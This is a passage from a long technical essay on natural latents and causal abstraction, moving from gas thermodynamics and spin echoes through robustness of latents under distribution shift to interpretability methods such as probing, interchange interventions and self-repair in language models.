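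Temperature can be natural over two times only if something limits this information. The surroundings might disturb the gas slightly. Or X1 and X2 might be measurements with finite precision, so that chaos magnifies the rounding errors until the later measurements are unpredictable. But if X1 is rounded, it leaves out details that could affect X2, and someone intervening could exploit them.

Josef Loschmidt described such an intervention in the nineteenth century. Suppose a gas starts in one half of a container and spreads to fill it. If we then reverse every molecule's velocity at once, the gas will retrace its path and gather in the original half. The reversal doesn't change the energy, because a molecule's kinetic energy depends on its speed, not its direction. So two settings of the molecules' velocities can have the same energy but lead to very different later states.

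These exceptional settings are extremely rare. If each of 100 molecules is equally likely to be in either half of the container, the chance of finding them all on the left is about 1 in 10^30. Someone who heats a gas without arranging its molecules will practically never produce a state that leads to such a setting. We could ignore the exceptions entirely if reaching them always required control over individual molecules.

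Returning a system to an earlier state doesn't always require knowing the positions or velocities of its particles. In *Spin Echoes and Loschmidt's Paradox*, Waugh, Rhim and Pines imagine a "Loschmidt demon" that does this using only large-scale manipulations and knowledge of the laws governing the system. One velocity reversal takes the particles back to their earlier positions but leaves them moving in the opposite direction, so the demon needs a second reversal to restore the earlier state completely.

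Waugh and his coauthors describe a thought experiment by the physicist Erwin Hahn in which this is possible. It uses charged particles that move in a plane and all have the same ratio of charge to mass. A strong magnetic field bends their paths into circles, and every particle completes a circle in the same time, whatever its speed. We leave the field on for three-quarters of a circle, reverse it for a quarter of a circle, and switch it off. Every particle then travels back along its original path. If the field is strong enough, the forces between the particles make little difference.

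Spin-echo experiments achieve a similar reversal in real materials. Some atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets that rotate in a magnetic field. If they start out aligned, they produce a combined signal, but small differences in the field make some rotate faster, and the signal fades. A radio pulse can then flip them so that the faster nuclei are behind the slower ones. As the faster ones catch up, the signal returns. Someone who measured only the total signal just before the pulse would find almost nothing and have no reason to expect the signal to return.

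Physics Today's *More on the demons of thermodynamics* cautions that the nuclei in Hahn's spin-echo experiments don't interact with each other, and that the echo doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics. So the experiments are not direct evidence that anyone could reverse an ordinary gas, whose molecules constantly collide. But Waugh and colleagues also describe producing echoes in solids whose nuclei do interact, by applying a strong burst of radio waves between two short pulses. They leave open whether every isolated system can be made to produce echoes.

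After ordinary heating, the energy of a gas is an excellent guide to its later state. The spin echoes show that this depends on the kind of intervention, and that a large-scale intervention can sometimes produce the exceptional states for which energy is a poor guide.

### From particles to fluids

If the temperature and density vary from place to place, we can divide space into patches and describe the gas as a fluid. Wentworth used this description in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* to question Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. In a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable summarises its own fixed group of detailed variables.

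Wentworth compared two equivalent descriptions of the particles. The first lists each particle's position and momentum, and the second lists the mass and momentum in each small region of space. A fluid model fits the second description well because each patch of fluid summarises a fixed group of regions. In the first description, particles move in and out of each patch, so no fixed grouping works. He concluded that the conjecture was probably wrong, since the same fluid model would be a constructive abstraction of the second description but not of the first.

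He later conceded in the comments that the example fails, because the fluid model doesn't satisfy Beckers and Halpern's definition of an abstraction. Suppose we want to set the density of one patch and leave the others alone. We have to move particles into or out of the patch, which changes the density somewhere else, and no fixed set of particles controls only that patch.

Wentworth offered a replacement counterexample in which one detailed variable records how the others have been shuffled. The coarse model unshuffles them, so all of its unshuffled variables depend on that record and can't have separate groups of detailed variables. He was fairly confident in the counterexample but asked readers to look for mistakes.

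Engineers control fluids with pumps and heaters, and fluid models predict the results well. Wentworth took the definition's failure here as a sign that it applies much less widely than he had thought. So if a latent fails to meet the definition, we shouldn't conclude that people can't usefully intervene on it.

### Informational and causal closure

A theorem by Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, might seem to connect prediction and control much more generally. It concerns a coarse variable Z that we compute from a detailed system X as both change over time. Z is *informationally closed* if someone who knows its past can't predict its future any better by also knowing the past of X:

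I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0

*Causal closure* compares two groupings of histories. The first puts two histories of X in the same class if they give the same probabilities for the future of Z. The second groups the histories of Z by the same rule. Z is causally closed if the two groupings match, so the history of Z contains every distinction in the history of X that matters for predicting Z.

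They prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent. If Z is informationally closed, the classes of Z's histories predict its future as well as the classes of X's histories do. Each grouping is also the coarsest that makes the best predictions possible from its own histories, so neither contains an unnecessary distinction, and the two must match. Conversely, if the classes match, they make equally good predictions, so Z is informationally closed.

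The energy of an isolated gas is closed in both senses because it never changes. A more interesting example in the paper is the Ehrenfest model, in which n molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, we choose a molecule at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber contains z molecules, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n.

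With 40 molecules, there are about 850 million ways to put 30 of them on the left, and all of them have the same effect on the future number of molecules in each chamber. The same rule applies even if we put all 40 on the left, which would almost never happen by chance. Each step involves a new random choice, so no arrangement can lead the molecules back to an earlier state, as one could in a gas that follows Newton's laws.

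But the number of molecules on the left isn't a natural latent over the states at two times. After a few steps, the individual molecules are still mostly where they were, so the number doesn't mediate between the two states. By the time their locations have mixed, the original number can't be recovered from the later state either. Closure only requires Z to predict its own future, while a natural latent has to account for everything X1 and X2 have in common.

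Rosas and his coauthors also show that energy is closed in a model of a magnet, but they assume that rearranging the atoms' magnetic directions never changes the energy. That assumption fails if only neighbouring atoms interact. Suppose six atoms in a ring each point up or down, and the energy depends on how many neighbouring pairs point in opposite directions. A ring with one atom pointing down has two such pairs, and so does a ring with three adjacent atoms pointing down, so the two rings have the same energy. Flipping one atom can lower the energy of the first ring but not of the second, which means the current energy is not enough to predict how the energy will change.

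Despite its name, causal closure is defined using only conditional probabilities, with no do(). Rosas and colleagues say that it guarantees the results of interventions only if the system is fully observed or, equivalently, if the interventions respect those conditional probabilities. Otherwise, it gives a best guess of those results from the available data. *Emergence* (2025), a review that summarises their work, omits this condition and describes causal closure as the ability to control a system without knowing its lower-level details.

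Even observing everything isn't enough to predict the effect of an intervention that creates a state that never normally occurs. Suppose a laptop holds a file that never changes, and every night the laptop copies it to a server. The server's file is then the same every day, so looking at the laptop doesn't help to predict it. The server's file is therefore informationally closed and, by the theorem, causally closed. But if the laptop's file contains a 0 and we overwrite the server's file with a 1, the server's file will contain a 0 again the next morning. The two files had never differed before, so we couldn't have estimated a conditional probability for this case from past observations. If we instead change both files to 1, they stay that way.

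## A channel that can be rewired: natural latents when the distribution changes

An intervention replaces one distribution over the parts with another. The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover such a change, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents have the same predictive distribution. Even when two distributions are close, their natural latents may not carry nearly the same information. Wentworth gave a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

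### A million bits or none

A channel receives a million random bits, X1, and outputs a million bits, X2. If it is intact, X2 is a copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 is random noise unrelated to X1. Alice assigns a probability of 2^-50, about one in 10^15, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to it being intact.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, because each gives the other's expected outcome a probability about 2^50 times too low. Both agents have an excellent natural latent:

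| Agent | Natural latent | Mediation error | Largest redundancy error | Information in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X1 | 0 | about 10^-9 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Bob | a constant | about 10^-9 bits | 0 | 0 |

We get the errors by multiplying the channel's million bits by the one-in-10^15 chance of being wrong. For a channel of N bits and a 2^-n chance of being wrong, the divergence is about n bits and the errors are about N/2^n. If we let N = 2^(n/2) and increase n, the errors shrink towards zero while the gap between the latents grows exponentially, so no bound of the kind we hoped for can exist.

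Fifty bits is small compared with the two million bits the channel handles, but the post acknowledges that the two distributions are not close in any ordinary sense. One transmission would settle the disagreement. Alice would be convinced that the channel is broken if the output differed from the input, and Bob would be convinced that it is intact if they matched, since noise has a 2^-1,000,000 chance of reproducing a million bits.

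Now suppose the channel is intact and someone rewires it by replacing the equation X2 = X1 with fresh noise. The natural latent was the whole message before the intervention, but afterward X1 and X2 are independent, so only a constant is natural. The message fails the third test because the reading rules that used to agree now give unrelated results.

It is hard to blame the definition for this. In the comments on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one reader points out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment could change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, so we should expect small updates to change concepts sometimes. Another doubts that a realistic agent would look for one latent over the mixture, and expects it to keep a separate latent for each hypothesis. A structural causal model likewise keeps a separate distribution for each intervention. A further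 suggestion was to measure the distance between distributions in a way that takes interventions into account.

### Resampling the parts

The post partly remedies this by choosing the latent with a fixed recipe from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. For each part Xi, the recipe separately draws a new value X'i from P(Xi | all the other parts). The latent, X', is the collection of these new values.

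In the shared-bit system, X2 reveals S but not A, so the new version of X1 has the same S and a fresh coin flip in place of A. The new version of X2 likewise keeps S and replaces B. X' therefore reveals nothing about the original parts except S.

For three or more parts, if any latent satisfies mediation and a stochastic form of redundancy with small errors, then X' does too, with errors larger by at most a fixed factor. A large enough error in X' therefore rules out any latent for which both errors are small. In a numerical check on a normal distribution, X' had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, slightly better than the 2.139 bits of the latent used to generate the data. By the theorem, no latent in that system can have mediation and redundancy errors both below about 0.13 bits.

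In the channel example, Alice's X' nearly always contains two copies of the message, while Bob's nearly always contains noise. Their latents still differ by about a million bits. But Alice and Bob now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, about what each value of X' implies about X. For instance, if both halves of X' hold the same message, both conclude that the channel copied it.

An addition to the post extends this to any two distributions P and Q over n parts. Let D be the divergence from P to Q, with averages taken under P:

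1. The divergence between the joint distributions of X and X' is D plus one term for each part, because P and Q also draw each X'i from different conditional distributions.
2. By the chain rule, none of those terms can exceed D, so the total is at most (n + 1)D.
3. The average divergence between P(X | X') and Q(X | X') is at most this total.

For the two-part channel, the bound is 150 bits. The post calls the factor of n mediocre and expects that someone can improve it.

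For many interventions, the bound guarantees nothing. If Alice were certain that the channel was intact, she would give every mismatch a probability of zero. Rewiring would produce mismatches, so the divergence from the new distribution to hers would be infinite. The bound is informative only about interventions that make existing combinations of the parts more or less common.

### What a little noise costs

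Even a small change to the distribution can destroy an exact natural latent. Suppose two parts hold the same bit, and we introduce a small chance that X1 = 0 while X2 = 1. Exact redundancy requires f1(X1) = f2(X2) for every pair of values that can occur. The parts are sometimes both 0, so f1(0) = f2(0), and the change adds the requirement that f1(0) = f2(1). Therefore f2(0) = f2(1), and the latent must be constant.

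The original bit remains a good approximate natural latent, as in the earlier example of a copy that is wrong one time in a hundred.

*Gaussian Natural Latents*, the introduction to a 2026 series of posts, reports a less favorable result for continuous variables. If two measurements, X1 and X2, are jointly normal with correlation ρ < 1, any latent that satisfies exact redundancy is independent of both. Approximate latents trade off errors in mediation against errors in redundancy, and the minimum combined error doesn't vanish as ρ approaches 1.

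The reason is that a second measurement remains useful however good the first one is. Suppose measurements X1 and X2 both record a normally distributed quantity W with equal, independent noise, so W mediates exactly between them. Once we know X1, learning X2 still provides ½ log2(1 + ρ) bits about W, where ρ is the correlation between X1 and X2. This approaches half a bit as the measurements become very precise. In that limit, the second measurement halves the variance of our estimate of W, which always provides half a bit.

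A latent that leaves some of the correlation unexplained can do better. If r is the correlation that remains once the latent is known, the errors are

mediation error = −½ log2(1 − r²)

redundancy error = ½ log2((1 + ρ)/(1 + r))

When ρ is close to 1, the two errors are equal at r = 1/2, where both are about 0.21 bits. The redundancy error here is the information that one part adds about the latent once we know the other part. The entropy version is never smaller, so the minimum applies to it too.

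If we round the temperature of a gas to a thousandth of a degree, two cubic-millimetre chunks give the same value almost every time. But the digits that rounding removes contain nearly seven bits that the chunks still share, so the rounded temperature is a poor mediator. The exact temperature mediates well but leaves about half a bit of redundancy error. Both errors concern differences of about a millionth of a degree, which wouldn't matter to an engineer, so we can't judge from an error's size in bits how much it matters in practice.

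If the measurements have many features, the best latent drops the weakly correlated ones entirely instead of blurring them all. According to the introduction, shared concepts will lose components one at a time as observers move apart, but the world isn't jointly Gaussian, and these results may reveal little about the general case. The earlier sensor example wasn't Gaussian, since the true value was either +1 or −1, and its errors were below a thousandth of a bit.

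### A latent that works in several regimes

Another approach is to require the latent to work in several distributions from the start. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) grew out of the question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car both redness. The first may be a natural latent over patches of the marker, and the second a natural latent over patches of the car.

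Suppose we have k regimes with distributions P1, ..., Pk over the same parts, and choose regime j with probability αj. We obtain the latent from the parts using the same rule, P(Λ | X), in every regime. The post's theorem is that if Λ is natural over the mixture, and remains so when the weights αj change, then Λ is natural in each regime.

Redundancy is the easy half. Let J be the regime. Knowing J can't increase our average uncertainty about Λ, so

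H(Λ | Xi) ≥ H(Λ | Xi, J) = α1 H1(Λ | Xi) + ... + αk Hk(Λ | Xi)

where Hj is the entropy within regime j. No term on the right is negative. So if the mixture's redundancy error is ε, the error in regime j is at most ε/αj. An error of 0.01 bits in the mixture, for example, guarantees an error of at most 0.1 bits in a regime that supplies a tenth of the data.

Mediation has no such bound. Suppose X1 is a fair bit in both of two regimes, with X2 = X1 in one and X2 = 1 − X1 in the other. If the regimes are equally common, X1 and X2 are independent in the mixture, so a constant latent satisfies mediation exactly there, but its mediation error within each regime is one bit.

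The theorem is meant to exclude such cases by requiring that small changes in the weights leave the error unchanged to first order. This condition seems too weak, since the example just given meets it when the weights are equal. The error is at its minimum there, so it doesn't change to first order. The proof appears to fail at a step that uses the same index for the regime it averages over and the regimes that make up the mixture.

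Requiring naturality at every possible weight does work, as the post notes, because we can put all the weight on one regime. For exact mediation with two regimes and two parts, three different weights are enough. Mediation requires

P(x1, x2, λ) P(λ) = P(x1, λ) P(x2, λ)

for all values. Each probability is a linear function of the weight α on the first regime, so both sides are quadratic in α. Two quadratics that agree at three points agree everywhere, including α = 0 and α = 1. With approximate mediation, the three weights also need to be well spread out, since small errors at similar weights can hide a large error elsewhere.

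### Using interventions as regimes

We can now test a latent by mixing undisturbed data with data from an intervention. Take the two files from earlier, which always hold the same fair bit. In some fraction of cases, we overwrite X1 with the result of a new coin flip. Let Λ be the bit in X2. Its redundancy error with respect to X1, in bits, depends on the causal structure:

| Share of cases in which we randomise X1 | Both copy a common cause | X2 copies X1 |
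|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

If X1 and X2 share a common cause, they disagree half the time when X1 is randomised. Randomising X1 in 10% of cases therefore makes the files disagree in 5% of cases, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.29 bits. If X2 instead copies X1, the files always match, even when X1 is randomised. The two structures have the same undisturbed distribution, but requiring Λ to remain natural across regimes distinguishes them.

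The theorem's bound is too loose to be useful here. Dividing 0.29 by 0.1 limits the error in the intervened regime to 2.9 bits, but the uncertainty about a single bit cannot exceed 1 bit. A large error in the mixture still suggests that the latent may fail in one of the regimes.

The test misses a different kind of failure. Suppose both files copy C, and so does an outcome Y that isn't one of the parts. In the second regime, we flip a new coin and write the result to both files. The files match in both regimes and hold a 1 half the time, so the distribution of the parts doesn't change, and Λ is an exact natural latent whatever the weights. But in the second regime, the files no longer carry any information about Y.

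The missing condition is that Y be independent of the regime once Λ is known:

P(Y | Λ, J) = P(Y | Λ)

In this example, if the regimes are equally common, J still provides about 0.31 bits of information about Y once we know Λ.

If we count each micro-intervention as a separate regime, this condition covers the first two of the three tests for that outcome. Every way of setting Λ to λ must give Y the same distribution, and that distribution must match the one in the undisturbed regime. Naturality in every regime, with the same reading rules, covers the third test.

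All of this applies only to the outcomes we measure and the regimes we include. In the example where Y = S xor A, the condition holds if every regime leaves A as a fair coin flip, but fails if we add a regime that fixes A at 0.

### Invariant prediction and hidden causes

Statisticians use the same condition to look for causes, in a method called invariant causal prediction. They collect data on Y and its possible causes in several regimes, then check, for each set of candidates, whether Y is independent of the regime given that set. The method reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes. If the regimes don't directly affect Y, and no confounder affects both Y and its causes, the set of Y's direct causes passes, so any variable the method reports must be one of them, apart from statistical errors. With data from a single regime, every set passes, including the empty one,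 so the method reports no variables.

Redundancy makes the method miss causes. Suppose Y copies the laptop file, X1, and in the second regime we overwrite both files with 1s. The empty set fails because Y = 1 becomes more common. But X1 and X2 each pass alone, because the files always match. No variable is in both sets, so the method returns no causes. If we replace the two files with the single candidate Λ, the method correctly identifies Λ as a cause. The natural latent is the better variable here, provided people always change both files together.

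Causal representation learning has the harder task of recovering hidden causal variables from raw data such as images. Its identifiability results specify when the data determine these variables, apart from harmless changes such as relabelling. Some of these results need no interventions. For example, if two views of the same scene share some hidden variables, paired observations can be enough to recover the shared variables as a block, under suitable assumptions. This resembles the uniqueness of natural latents, and neither result determines which variables cause which.

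Finding the individual hidden variables and the arrows between them usually requires stronger assumptions or interventional data. If the hidden variables affect one another linearly and the raw data are a linear function of them, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough, provided it cuts that variable off from its causes. In the worst case, each of these interventions is needed. Some results for nonlinear systems use two interventions on each hidden variable.

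These results generally assume that interventions change the hidden variables but not their relation to the raw data. Changing the source that both files copy fits this assumption, but overwriting a file or a batch of sensor readings does not.

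## Neural networks: features that can be decoded and features that are used

With files, sensors and gases, someone who has only the distribution has to guess which variables cause which. Researchers don't have to guess with a neural network, because it is a program. They know all of its equations, and they can set any internal value and run it again. Even so, a feature can be easy to read from the internal values but have no influence on the output.

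In a toy network, the input is a fair bit S, two hidden units H1 and H2 each copy S, and the output Y copies H2. S is an exact natural latent over H1 and H2, but setting H1 doesn't change Y, because Y depends only on H2.

Now let the output be 1 if either unit is 1. The output depends on both units, but one can mask a change to the other. When S = 1, setting H1 to 0 has no effect because H2 is still 1. When S = 0, setting H1 to 1 changes the output. If three units copy S and the output is their majority vote, changing a single unit never affects the output, although the output depends on all three.

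### Probing and swapping

Researchers usually look for a feature by *probing*. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the feature's value, and record the activations (the values of the hidden units) at one place in the network. They then train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the feature from the activations, and test it on new inputs.

A probe tests redundancy for a single part. Its average log loss, in bits, is an upper bound on H(Λ | Xi), so a low loss shows that the part nearly determines the feature. In the toy networks, a probe on H1 is always right, whether or not the output depends on H1.

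To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers can change it with an *interchange intervention*. A post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds two of them to get an intermediate sum, then adds the third. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the hypothesised algorithm on 1, 3 and 5. The intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9.
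2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. The intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Repeat the first run with the intermediate sum from the second. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Do the same to the network, copying the activation that supposedly holds the intermediate sum from the second run into the first.

If the network also outputs 14, that is evidence that the activation plays the role of the intermediate sum. The post adds that if swapping an activation never affects the output, we could discover that it has no causal role. The majority vote is a counterexample, because swapping any one unit has no effect, but swapping two always sets the output to the new value.

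Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) say in *Causal Abstraction* that a complete set of such tests should establish that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, much as Beckers and Halpern used the term. This means that each variable in the algorithm summarises its own group of the network's variables, and interventional consistency holds whenever we set whole groups. The algorithm may ignore some of the network's variables.

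Few networks meet this standard exactly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For the toy networks, let the algorithm copy the input to a variable S and then copy S to the output. If we draw both inputs at random, the accuracies are:

| Output rule | Swap H1 only | Swap H2 only | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|
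| Y = H2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Y = H1 or H2 | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Swapping both units gives a perfect score in each network, so it confirms that the pair carries S to the output but can't distinguish the two output rules. Swapping one unit at a time distinguishes them.

### Removing a feature

An early experiment on language models found real features that resemble the unused copy in H1. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

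Removing anything from a representation might do damage, so they also removed the same number of directions at random. BERT's original accuracy was 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
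| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

The probes found phrase boundaries with far better accuracy than the 59% or so expected from guessing. But removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used it in an earlier layer. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was not correlated with how much removal harmed BERT's predictions, though six is too few to rule out a correlation.

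The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations in particular is weak, because the experiment removed up to 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activation vectors, and removing random dimensions did almost as much damage. The result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3%. BERT may therefore make some use of phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word from context.

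### Later layers can compensate

Elazar and colleagues removed information just before the final prediction, when few later computations could respond to the change. If information is removed earlier, the rest of the network may compensate for the loss.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score for every possible next word. We can therefore measure a layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the predicted word. Its total effect is the change in that score when we replace the layer's output with its output for another prompt and let the later layers respond.

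On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers lose an input they might need. But when the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), a later attention layer often contributed more to the score. Some late layers that normally reduce the score of the predicted word also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

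McGrath and colleagues illustrate compensation with a simple model. A component x normally equals the input u, and the output is

y = x + f, where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Normally y = u. If we remove x by setting it to 0, the backup f switches on and y is still u, so someone who only tried removing x would conclude that it didn't matter. But replacing x with another value does change y. If u = 2, for example, setting x to 5 raises y from 2 to 7.

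Compensation is less consistent in real models. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, while models processed ordinary text. They found compensation, or *self-repair*, in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the correct word's score even rose after they removed a head that had supported it.

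Some of this self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup copy. Before computing the scores, the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. If a head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the total, removing the head makes the total smaller, and the smaller divisor amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15 and we remove a head that contributed 0.5. If the divisor also shrinks by about 2%, the score becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The score falls by only 0.21, so rescaling has made up for more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could account for about 30% of self-repair. A small response to removing a feature therefore isn't enough to show that the network stores the feature twice.

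*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in models running without any intervention. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added to the running total. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions is about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions and 0 would mean unrelated ones. Contributions from layers further apart do not oppose each other on average. The pattern is absent early in training and develops gradually.

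Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer's correction changed to match. They suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the inappropriate ones. If so, a probe may find a feature that the next layer is about to remove. They also suggest that this helps explain why people steering a model often have to amplify a feature enormously. The thermostat in the earlier gas example similarly cancelled a change made to the gas alone.

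### Swaps that create unnatural states

When a network compensates for an intervention, it uses its normal mechanisms. But an intervention can also put the network in a state that no input would produce, and the response may then involve mechanisms that are normally inactive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, examines when this happens and when it matters.

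They start with a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates can produce unnatural points like this for any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods of intervention on real networks, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

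Redundancy makes the problem worse. In the toy network, H1 and H2 are always both 0 or both 1, so changing one alone always produces an impossible pair. We can make this precise for any exact natural latent Λ over two parts with finitely many values. Take x1 from a run with one input and x2 from a run with another:

- If both runs had the same latent value λ, mediation gives the combination a probability of P(λ) P(x1 | λ) P(x2 | λ). This is above zero, so the combination occurs naturally.
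- If the latent values differed, redundancy makes the combination impossible.

So swapping one part produces a natural state exactly when the swap leaves the latent unchanged. To change the latent and still get a natural state, we have to change both parts, as with the two files.

Unnatural states are not always a problem. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in the *behavioural null space*, meaning that adding it never changes the output. In a slide on the paper, they show a layer that computes a − b and 2a − 2b from two activations a and b. Adding 1 to both activations changes neither result. In the toy network where Y copies H2, setting H1 is harmless in the same way.

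Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. The slides distinguish between finding *a* pathway that produces a behaviour and finding *the* pathway that produces it. An unnatural state might activate a pathway that can produce the behaviour but never does so normally. Finding such a pathway would support the first claim but be misleading about the second.

The paper constructs a small network in which this happens. Its score is the sum of three hidden units that can't go below zero, and a score above zero means class A. Natural inputs from class A activate either the first unit or the second, and those from class B activate none. A common way to turn one class into another is to add the average difference between the two classes' activations. Doing this to an input from class B seems to work, because the score rises above zero. But for one of the two kinds of class B input,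 the whole score comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates. Someone who checked only the output would wrongly think they had found how the network recognises class A.

The harm can also be easy to miss when the intervention is tested in a few ordinary contexts. In an extended version of the network, the altered input still gives class A in many contexts, but the output switches to a third class, C, if a separate context signal rises above 0.75. Working through the network's equations shows that natural inputs give class C only if the signal exceeds 1.25.

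### Keeping interventions close to natural states

Features are often spread over many units, so distributed alignment search looks for them by rotating the activations into new coordinates, swapping some of those coordinates, and rotating back. It usually learns the rotation by rewarding swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts. To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a *counterfactual latent loss*, which penalizes the distance between the altered activations and the average of natural activations that have the feature values the swap was supposed to produce.

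In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a simulated task with ten classes, a version that used only the new loss reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised accuracy from 99.7% to 99.9%. The rotations it learned also worked better on classes not used to find them.

In the toy network where Y = H2, the penalty discourages the unnatural states needed to find out which copy of a redundant feature matters. Swapping H2 alone always gives the right output, so it earns the usual reward. But if the two inputs differ, the resulting pair is (0, 1) or (1, 0), while the natural target is (1, 1) or (0, 0). The penalty disappears only if we swap both units, which gives a natural state but no longer shows that H1 has no effect.

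Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee an intervention will avoid hidden pathways, and they have no general method for identifying harmful cases. An average of natural states can also be unnatural. In their small network, the average of the two class A inputs gets a score of zero, so the network would not assign it to class A.

### When the mapping is too flexible

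So far, the danger has been that an intervention gives a misleading answer about a particular feature. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that interventional tests can also be too easy to pass. Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping between activations and new coordinates. With no limit on the mapping, they prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

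1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Every layer's activations determine the input exactly.
3. Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets a sufficiently complicated mapping identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself, so the network doesn't have to compute them. After a swap, the third assumption lets the mapping choose activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm predicts.

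The result covers interventions built from values that some input produces, which is the kind researchers normally use. It proves that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. So Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings and tested them on new examples. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. For this task, they tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then chooses one.

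With a flexible mapping, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on this task, although they couldn't complete the sentences. Rotations came close to 100% only in a fully trained model. In a different task, an algorithm that stored an exact copy of its first input stayed at about 50% with every kind of mapping, apparently because even the flexible one wasn't powerful enough.

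Sutter and colleagues conclude that an interventional test is informative only when combined with an assumption about how networks store information. Allowing only rotations is one such assumption, but there is evidence that networks store some features in other ways. A test that allows too few kinds of transformation could miss those features, while one that allows too many could find algorithms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks.

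### What a direct test of natural latents would involve

None of these experiments measures both mediation and redundancy for the same feature, so they are only indirect evidence about natural latents in networks. Natural latents could supply one of the constraints that Sutter and colleagues want. A natural latent over given parts is unique up to relabelling, so most variables in an arbitrary algorithm would not qualify. The constraint helps only if researchers choose the parts before they search for a mapping.

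Two layers of a network are a poor choice of parts if each layer determines the input exactly, because the only natural latent over them is then the complete input. Similarly, the only natural latent over the states of a perfectly isolated gas at two times is its complete state. Groups of units within one layer, or the activations at different words in a passage, are better candidates because each can omit some information about the input.

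For a candidate feature over such parts, a direct test could have three steps:

1. **Redundancy.** Train a probe on each part separately and measure how much uncertainty about the feature remains.
2. **Mediation.** Swap one part between inputs that have the same value of the feature. If mediation holds, a large set of random swaps leaves the joint distribution of the parts unchanged. If the later layers depend only on these parts, the distribution of outputs should also stay the same.
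3. **Use.** Change the feature in all the parts together and then in each part alone, and compare the effects on the output.

The first two steps can succeed for a feature that the network never uses. If H1 and H2 both copied S but the output did not depend on either unit, S would still be an exact natural latent, and only the third step would show that changing it had no effect.

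## Two agents with the same predictions: what follows for the natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

1. **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that is relevant far away.
2. **Human-compatibility.** People use these summaries in everyday thought and language.
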